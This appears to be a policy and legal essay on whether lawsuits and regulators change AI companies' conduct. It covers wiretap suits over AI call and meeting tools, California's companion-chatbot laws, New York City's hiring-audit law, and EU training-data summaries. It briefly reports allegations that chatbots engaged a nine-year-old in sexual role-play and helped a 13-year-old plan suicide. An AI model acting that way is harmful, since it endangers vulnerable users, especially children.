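The tests also give vendors different incentives. Under the extension test, a vendor can protect itself by not training on customers' calls. Under the capability test, promising not to train may not help much, because a vendor that holds the recordings could still break the promise. It is safest getting consent from every caller, and once it has consent, it has little reason not to train on the calls. The capability test makes lawsuits easier, but it may therefore do less to change how AI companies use data.

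Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so she did not find that Google had broken the law. Google was still trying to get a third amended complaint dismissed in September 2026, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026). One dispute was whether callers had consented through the policies of the businesses they were calling.

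### The cases that followed

Plaintiffs' lawyers filed similar suits over AI call-centre tools without waiting for a verdict. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* counts more than a dozen after the February 2025 decision. Bloomberg Law's *Wiretap Suits Pit Old Privacy Laws Against New AI Technology* counts at least a dozen since 2023. Both figures are far below the hundreds of suits filed each year in Illinois, though each wiretap suit could involve a very large class.

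| Case | Product | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Call-centre assistant | Proceeds, February 2025 | Google could use the calls itself |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Assistant that takes restaurant orders | Proceeds, August 2025 | Vendor could use the calls itself |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Call analysis | Proceeds, November 2025 | Vendor could use the calls, and allegedly did |
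| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Transcription of calls to dental clinics | Dismissed, January 2026 | Exception in federal law |
| *Thele v. Google* | Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed, July 2026; since amended | No concrete harm alleged |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Meeting note-taker | Proceeds in part, August 2026 | Vendor allegedly used conversations for training |

In the ConverseNow case, Eliza Taylor phoned Domino's to order a pizza. She alleged that ConverseNow could use callers' words to improve its products and develop new ones, according to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge held that this allegation was enough for her CIPA claims to proceed (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

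The dental case involved similar technology, but the claim was brought only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The provider, RingCentral, sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", so the judge considered listening and transcribing essential to its service. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, expect plaintiffs to favour states with laws like California's. In effect, a vendor selling the same product nationwide has to plan for the strictest state whose residents might be on a call.

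Standing is the most serious obstacle for plaintiffs in federal court. To sue there, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, even if the statute doesn't require a financial loss. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 case about website tracking, a federal appeals court held that routine tracking does not injure anyone unless it collects embarrassing or otherwise private information. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that this undermines the capability test, because a vendor that is only able to misuse a conversation has not yet hurt anyone.

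The prediction has been only partly right so far. The judge in the Invoca case adopted the capability test after *Popa*. But *Thele* failed in July 2026 because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that Gemini had actually accessed (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). Plaintiffs can also avoid this problem by suing in state court, where the standing rules can be looser. Bleicher and Landis think this is probably why a woman who sued the voice-AI company SoundHound in July 2026 made only state-law claims.

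### Note-takers that nobody can see

Otter sells software that records and transcribes online meetings. It argued that it was not a third party because it worked for whoever had switched the software on. In August 2026 a federal judge disagreed, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own machine-learning models. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that federal wiretap and Illinois biometric claims also survived. Plaintiffs have a stronger argument here than in *Ambriz*, since allegations of actual use would probably satisfy the extension test too. But the judge dismissed a claim of unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action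 Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Otter's rival Granola captures sound directly from a user's computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. Its website advertised, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." In July 2026 a woman who had never used Granola sued, alleging that it had recorded her through someone else's account. She concedes in her complaint that the company offers notices, such as a message in the meeting chat, but says customers have to turn them on. She also alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meetings to improve its models unless the customer opts out, a choice other participants don't get.

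If the complaints are accurate, the earlier cases did little to deter these two companies. Granola was advertising its invisibility more than a year after *Ambriz*. SoundHound's product closely resembles ConverseNow's, and the suit against it came almost a year after the ConverseNow ruling. Yet the plaintiff says that when she called a Chipotle restaurant, she heard only that the call "will be recorded", with no mention of an AI company. Vendors may have judged that a prominent warning would drive away customers immediately, while a lawsuit might never come or might end in a modest settlement. For Granola, the warning would also remove a selling point.

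The suits now extend beyond calls and meetings. Patients in California have sued over AI tools that allegedly recorded their medical appointments and then produced notes falsely stating that the patients had consented. *AI chatbots* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes two class actions accusing OpenAI of sending users' queries to Meta and Google through trackers embedded in the ChatGPT website.

### What vendors have changed

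There is much more published advice than evidence of change. Saladrigas and colleagues tell companies to obtain and document express consent from everyone before AI processing begins, to check default settings, and to look closely at who bears liability in contracts with AI vendors. MoFo, another law firm, gives similar advice on AI note-takers. Some clients have surely followed it, but law firms have a commercial reason to give it either way. Granola does offer optional notices and a training opt-out, but nothing links these features to a lawsuit.

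Companies may also learn to write less revealing privacy policies. The SoundHound plaintiff quotes the company's policy, which says it uses conversations to improve its services, as evidence that SoundHound was listening for its own purposes. *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Lia, 2026) notes that courts still accept privacy policies as evidence of consent in some wiretap cases. A frank policy can therefore help a company against people who agreed to it but hurt it against people who never saw it, which probably includes people who order food by phone through SoundHound.

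A settlement also does not necessarily mean that a product changed. In March 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had eavesdropped on its users, according to Mealey's *$68M Settlement For Google Assistant Eavesdropping Claims Gets Preliminary OK* (2026). The payment settles claims about past conduct. Like Google's far larger settlement with Texas, it is not by itself evidence that the company changed its product.

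Companies can also try to change the law. A California bill, SB 690, would exempt much ordinary commercial data processing from the wiretap act. The state senate passed it in June 2025, and Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* describes it as a limit on suits over website trackers. Judges were still allowing such claims in November 2026, when one let a customer sue a laser hair-removal chain for allegedly sharing her health information with Google, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*. A vendor that expects the legislature to change the law in its favor, as Illinois did for employers in 2024, has less reason to redesign its product now.

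### California's companion chatbot law

California's chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which can include general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. It excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours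 to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027.

A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can seek an injunction, attorneys' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not define how to count violations. If a court counted every missed break reminder, a child who chatted for six hours without a break on each of 100 days would have missed 200 reminders, for $200,000 in damages. If it counted the missing feature as one violation, the same child would get the greater of $1,000 or her actual damages.

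The injury requirement makes SB 243 harder to sue under than the Illinois biometric law, which allows suits over a missing form alone. Each user would have to show how a violation hurt her, so lawyers will have difficulty combining thousands of claims. The law also provides no civil penalties for the state to collect, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*.

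In December 2026, Focal News reported in *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* that Nadeze Connelly was suing Google and the developer of PolyBuzz, a role-playing app, for negligence, product liability and violation of California's chatbot law. She alleges that a YouTube ad led her nine-year-old daughter to the app, where a chatbot engaged the girl in days of sexually explicit and violent role-play. The chatbot law is presumably SB 243, since it was the only California law on companion chatbots in force at the time.

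Connelly's lawyer says that nobody checked the girl's age. This may look very bad to a jury, but it could weaken the claim under SB 243, because the rules on sexual content apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. An operator that avoids learning users' ages may escape those duties. Connelly's allegation that there was no warning is a simpler argument, because the duty to warn applies whatever the operator knows. It is also unclear whether Google, which offered the app in its store, counts as an operator.

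### Wrongful-death suits came first

Families were suing chatbot companies well before SB 243. One sued Character.AI, a popular companion app, in autumn 2024, and the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). These cases rest mainly on ordinary tort law, which lets people sue over negligence and defective products without any AI statute. Companion platforms have settled five wrongful-death cases, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

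The largest changes to chatbots followed these suits and came before SB 243 took effect. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the Raine suit and launched them in late September 2025, about two weeks before the governor signed SB 243, which does not require them. ChatGPT had also started suggesting breaks during long sessions that August, before any law required it to.

It is less clear whether SB 243 influenced Character.AI. On October 29, 2025, sixteen days after the signing, the company said that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, citing news reports and questions from regulators. This ban went much further than the law, which required only disclosures, reminders and content measures for known minors. The law may have made teenage users seem not worth the trouble, but lawsuits from families and the publicity around them are the likelier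 cause. The company already faced several such lawsuits, including three that Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported in September.

How well the ban worked is also uncertain. Kentucky later sued Character.AI, alleging that its age limits and content filters were ineffective or easy to bypass, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

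There is less evidence of change after January 2026. The PolyBuzz complaint suggests that at least one operator did little. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a family accused Google's Gemini of helping a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. Neither allegation has been proved, and lawsuits provide no information about chats in which a crisis referral worked.

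SB 243 probably adds little to the threat of a wrongful-death verdict, since a $1,000 minimum is irrelevant to a family claiming millions. It helps plaintiffs more when injuries are smaller, because it makes the company pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees and spells out duties that the plaintiff would otherwise have to establish. The law also leaves other remedies intact, and in California a plaintiff can use a breach of a safety statute to help prove negligence. Its main effect may eventually be in tort cases, where plaintiffs could use it as a list of precautions that a careful company should have taken.

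### Is it the right to sue that changes conduct?

A private right of action makes it easier to apply an old law to a new product. Ambriz's lawyers could test a new theory against Google without an attorney general's permission, while an official with a limited budget might never have brought the case. Once one judge had accepted the theory, other law firms could copy the complaint.

But the right to sue is not enough. Illinois had one for more than six years before anyone filed a class action. Lawyers also need a client they can find, a legal theory that judges accept, and damages large enough to pay for the work. Even when all of these exist, as they do for California's wiretap law, vendors may respond with a better consent notice and keep using conversations as before. The best-documented product changes followed suits over children's deaths. In those cases, the companies faced potentially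 large damages and terrible publicity, and could not fix the problem with a notice.

Companies lobby as if private suits matter. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups opposed a bill to tighten SB 243's rules for minors, partly because of how it would interact with the private right of action, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought rules that exempt some of their key products. Such lobbying is evidence that companies expect enforcement, but they can also lobby instead of changing their products.

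The legislature has already replaced part of SB 243 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The governor signed it in September 2026, and most of it applies from July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators will have to determine each user's age or protect everyone as if they were children, so they will no longer benefit from not knowing users' ages. Operators that admit children must also assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and submit to independent audits.

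Adam's Law also relies less on families for enforcement. As the bill stood in July, public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Families could still sue, but only over actual harm and with no guaranteed minimum. At those rates, one negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost an operator $500 million, and prosecutors would not have to prove how it had injured each child.

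## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: what employers did when nobody checked

Adam's Law will require independent audits of some chatbots. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of hiring software since July 2023, so employers there have had more than three years to respond. The city's law gives job applicants no right to sue. One city agency enforces it and relies mostly on complaints from applicants, who usually can't tell whether an employer has broken it.

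### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score, rank or filter candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates in advance that they will use the software.

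The city council passed the law in late 2021. *What's the NYC hiring law?*, a customer guide from the interview-software seller HireVue, gave January 1, 2023 as the start date. But the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the agency in charge, went through two drafts and two public hearings before issuing its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) that April. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

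Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. As Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024), the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If it means one tool, the most an employer could owe for a year is

365 × $1,500 = $547,500

The law doesn't require hiring tools to meet any standard of fairness. As far as this law is concerned, an employer whose tool turns out to favor white applicants can keep using it if the employer posts the audit results. Legislators were relying on publicity to embarrass employers, help applicants decide where to apply, and push software companies to build fairer tools.

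### How an auditor computes an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the group selected at the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
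| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.8 |

Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. Such a ratio does not settle whether the employer broke discrimination law.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large disparities among the top scorers. A tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median but fill the top tenth mostly with men, and an employer might interview only the top tenth.

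Missing data can matter even more. Suppose 20 more people applied in the example but did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the impact ratio would be 0.67. If all 20 had advanced instead, the ratio would be 1.0. The reported ratio of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either a serious disparity or no disparity.

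Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios they could check would have been below 0.8. They accept that this is unlikely, and the figure falls to 28% if applicants with missing data resemble the others.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the DCWP's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. So one company may need an audit while another using the same software does not. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside a résumé and an interview can claim that the score is never the main factor, and outsiders have no way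 to check.

Software companies and employers wanted a narrow law. Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms* reports that a business group tried to remove the bias audit, partly because no standards for one existed. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 comments on the last draft of the rules and interviewed 16 people who worked on audits or advised on them. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry had asked.

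The law's test for which hiring software must be audited spares employers from auditing software that barely affects their decisions, and it may encourage other employers to rely less on scores. But an employer can also avoid the law by describing its hiring process differently, without changing it.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites.

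| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students could not see notices that employers send after a person applies, and they missed some hard-to-find audits. But the researchers drew the sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, so the share among ordinary employers was probably below the 5% in the table.

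Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use hiring software. It may use software that the law doesn't cover, or that it has decided the law doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, or it may have an audit that it chose not to publish. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the public can count only the employers that comply.

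The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied, 23 of them saying the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest change in hiring practice in the study, though nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software treated applicants more fairly.

The students began their search less than four months after the law took effect, when employers had no record from which to judge how strict the city would be. The low numbers therefore can't be a reaction to years without fines. Employers either had concluded that the law didn't apply to them, didn't know about it, or were willing to take a chance on an agency they knew little about.

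Later evidence fits better with employers learning that nobody was checking. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 audit reports, some covering several tools or jobs, from 31 organizations. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use, but they could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or posted a new audit that the researchers didn't find. Even so, the yearly audit doesn't seem to have become the kind of routine that kept American factories complying between inspections.

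### Why a company might pay for an audit and not publish it

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer in the Wright study took down an audit that had shown impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

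Posting a bad result can be riskier than posting nothing, because it gives federal officials and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. The law offers no protection against this. Suppose an employer has already paid for its audit. Let p be the chance of a city fine if it doesn't publish, f the fine, q the added chance of a discrimination case if it does, and D the cost of that case. Publishing makes financial sense only if

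q × D < p × f

If publishing a bad audit adds a 2% chance of a $5 million lawsuit, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. With a maximum yearly fine of $547,500, the employer would publish only if the chance of being fined that amount exceeded 18%. An employer with a good audit has much less to fear from a lawsuit, so even a small chance of a fine should be enough to make it publish. Under a law like this one, employers will therefore tend to publish good audits and withhold bad ones.

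The fear of a federal case may have been exaggerated. In 2023, federal officials settled their first case over automated hiring bias for $365,000, less than the city's maximum fines for one year. A private class action could cost far more, but the low settlement suggests that employers saw almost no chance that the city would fine them.

Published results partly support the idea that employers hide bad audits. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail to reach that threshold. But in a larger collection of 116 audits, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53%. Each audit contains many ratios and needs only one low one to count toward the 53%, so the two findings are closer than they look. Still, many employers evidently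 published results that a plaintiff's lawyer could use.

Some published audits were close to symbolic compliance. A few used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case the auditor had a computer generate the scores at random, so the audit could reveal nothing about how the tool treats people. Other audits pooled data on applicants from several employers or from across the country. DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), which covers a test for interns and new graduates, used data on applicants nationwide from 2022 to 2024. Gerchick and colleagues think that Burlington, JetBlue, Citizens and Pfizer posted results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules permit pooling, but an applicant to one of these companies would learn little from the results about how that company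 uses the software.

### The companies that build the tools

Local Law 144 puts no duties on software vendors, most of which are outside the city's jurisdiction, but some acted before their customers did. Of the first 19 audits that researchers found in the summer of 2023, five came from vendors.

Harver, a vendor of tests for job applicants, approached its customers and offered to take on the audit for them, as Frida Polli, its chief data science officer, explained in HR Brew's *How recruiting software company Harver is adjusting to the NYC AI law*. Harver chose the outside auditor and expanded its work with another firm to check the figures before the auditor saw them. HireVue commissioned its own outside audits in January 2023, six months before enforcement began.

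Vendors had a commercial reason to pay for audits. A vendor with hundreds of customers can remove an obstacle to many sales with one audit, much as a maker of fingerprint clocks in Illinois can add a consent screen for every employer that buys one. If Harver's account is typical, customers were not demanding audits, but vendors expected them to worry about the law. Vendors therefore seem to have acted in anticipation of enforcement, though HireVue and Harver also advertise their fairness, and Harver had published audit data the year before.

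Other vendors were less helpful. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendor cooperation was "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying, and that getting the data had required an aggressive stance. When the results were bad, some clients insisted that they must have sent the wrong data.

There is no documented case of a vendor changing a tool because of the law. This is weak evidence that none did, because the published audits don't identify software versions. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a change in a tool's results between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from a different set of applicants. Several auditors also sold advice on reducing bias, and some clients may have acted on it privately. HireVue already reviewed its tests for bias every year before the law, so the law mainly added an outside auditor and publication.

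An employer that finds bias in its hiring software usually can't retrain the model, because it rents the software from a vendor. It has to persuade the vendor to fix the problem, switch to another product or rely less on the score.

### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

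One reason was that complaints did not reach the agency. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline, posing as applicants with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls were misdirected. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city's website also lacked clear instructions for filing a complaint about a hiring tool. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that complaint volume was "extremely low" and that the DCWP had not looked into why. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and benefits if employers worry about enforcement.

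The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results. The DCWP has a workbook for such reviews and can consult the city's technology office, but it had used neither for these companies.

All 32 companies were on the list because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found their published audits. The review left out companies that posted nothing. This gave employers a reason not to publish, since a flawed audit could attract the city's attention and they could avoid it by posting none.

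It is unclear how much of this the DCWP could have avoided. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the agency could look for violations without waiting for complaints but rarely did. The DCWP replied that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak evidence that violations were rare, since an agency that doesn't look at companies without published audits is unlikely to find widespread violations.

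The DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified.

### A new commissioner in 2026

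Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. The city council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

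None of this changed employers' duties under Local Law 144, but it may have made fines considerably more likely. It also gave employers more reason to worry about past violations. At the top rate, an employer that had used one unaudited tool every day since July 2023 could have faced about $1.8 million in fines by mid-November 2026, if the city could still penalize the earliest days.

Lawyers had started warning their clients before Levine's first year was over. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement, and Washington Legal Foundation (2026) included the Comptroller's findings in a briefing for employers that August. A critical report about the enforcer thus had some of the effect that news of a fine has in other industries. DLA Piper's advice included a "privileged" review of existing audits, meaning that lawyers supervise the review so the company can try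 to keep it confidential. Employers that follow this advice may find and fix real problems, but the public might not hear about them.

### When a missing document proves nothing

An employer in New York City that posts no audit may be doing nothing wrong, so a missing audit isn't proof of a violation, as a paper mill's missing monthly report was. This limits what larger fines or a tougher commissioner can achieve. If the DCWP fined every violator it detected but detected only one in fifty, the expected cost of ignoring the law for a year would be about $11,000 per tool at the maximum rate. Many employers might reasonably prefer that to publishing a bad audit.

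The same problem makes it hard to judge the law. Groves and colleagues conclude that it failed to create an effective system of audits, and the small number of published reports supports that conclusion. But there would also be few reports if most employers really do give software scores little weight. Wright and colleagues see some value in the law because it made employers find out what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One auditor called the law "the first pancake", which comes out badly but makes the next ones better.

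Both research teams suggest ways to make violations visible. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight recruiters say they give it. Gerchick and colleagues would have employers send their audits to the agency, which would publish them all in one place. Businesses would object to the first idea, with some reason, because it would require audits of tools that hardly affect anyone's chances of being hired. It would be cheaper to require every large employer to file a short signed statement that lists its hiring tools and, for any it believes the law doesn't cover, explains why. The city could then penalize employers that don't file, without having to prove how they hire, and could check a sample of the explanations.

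## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI: a year of duties without fines

Companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the European Union knew when enforcement could begin, whereas New York employers could only guess whether the city would ever check on them. The companies' duties under the AI Act began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them exactly a year later. The case therefore isolates the effect of anticipated enforcement better than the Texas biometric law does.

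### The duties and the dates

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help copyright holders judge whether a developer respected their rights, and must list all the large public datasets used.

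Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Its developer must then assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Act's 7% maximum is for banned practices. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

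Models already on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, does not seem to have changed these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but the Commission started enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

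This timetable creates a different incentive from the biometric laws. An Illinois employer that ignored the law for a year owed money for that year even if it later complied, whereas a developer can fix a missing summary by publishing one. If the Commission does not punish delays from before August 2026, a company that published on the last day of the year without fines faced no more risk of a penalty than one that published on the first. The deterrence model therefore predicts that companies would wait until just before the deadline.

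### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to a Commission announcement reprinted by Portugal Global, a Portuguese trade agency. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers, while its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

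A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to prove compliance in some other way. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also said in 2025 that it would assume good faith during the first year if a signatory had not yet carried out all its commitments. Under the Act, the Commission must take these commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore reduced legal risk for little extra effort if a company expected to follow most of the rules anyway.

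The day before the duties began, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. A later version of the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page has 21 full signatories, among them Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. When Google signed, it said it still feared the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe.

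Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. Both companies still have the same legal duties, since the Act applies to everyone who supplies these models in the EU. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed either.

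### New models, no summaries

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral with its 3-series models in early December. All three companies had signed the Code, but none published a training-data summary with these models, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out. Each instead described its training data in a few sentences. OpenAI mentioned public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers, but named no datasets.

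Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) got much the same result from the first systematic search, reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They looked through search engines, model pages, legal pages and technical reports. By January 20, 2026, they had found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

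The four developers known to have published a summary in the first months were Hugging Face, the Swiss National AI Initiative, a Polish open-source project called SpeakLeash, and the image-model company Bria AI. Of these, only Bria is on the Commission's list of the Code's signatories. The most prominent signatories published no summary in that period.

To judge quality, Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 small questions and scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight on the important ones. They averaged the scores into two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness to someone trying to exercise their rights. The Swiss summary scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for its Phi-4 model, scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question about whether it trained on public datasets by saying that it follows all relevant laws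 on personal information. Microsoft had released Phi-4 in 2024, however, so the model did not need a summary until 2027.

The successful summaries make it hard to argue that the task was too difficult. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that well-funded companies should be able to do what small research teams managed. They suspect that large developers were exploiting the Commission's lack of enforcement powers. But the large companies also had more to explain, because their training data came from more sources, some of them the subject of copyright lawsuits. They also had little time, since the AI Office published the template only nine days before the duty to use it began.

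### The rush before August 2026

The large developers began publishing in the months before the deadline.

| Date | Summaries found | Large developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2026 | 4, plus Microsoft's document | None from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI |
| Mid-2026 | For 11 models from 7 developers | Google, Meta and OpenAI had published |
| August 7, 2026 | 39 | Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published too |
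| December 2, 2026 | 80 | All six, though not for every model |

The figures for mid-2026 come from a personal dataset that Maynard describes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. He attributes most of the gaps to the later deadline for older models. That deadline can't explain why Mistral had not published a summary for the models it released in December 2025, or why Anthropic had not published one for Fable 5, then its flagship.

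The August count comes from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the same Dublin group as the January study. The lab welcomed the many new summaries it found by the deadline, but some may have been online for longer, because the researchers had great difficulty finding them. They found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral partly by accident, and OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. Still, overlooked pages can't easily explain why the count went from none of the six largest developers to all six in under seven months.

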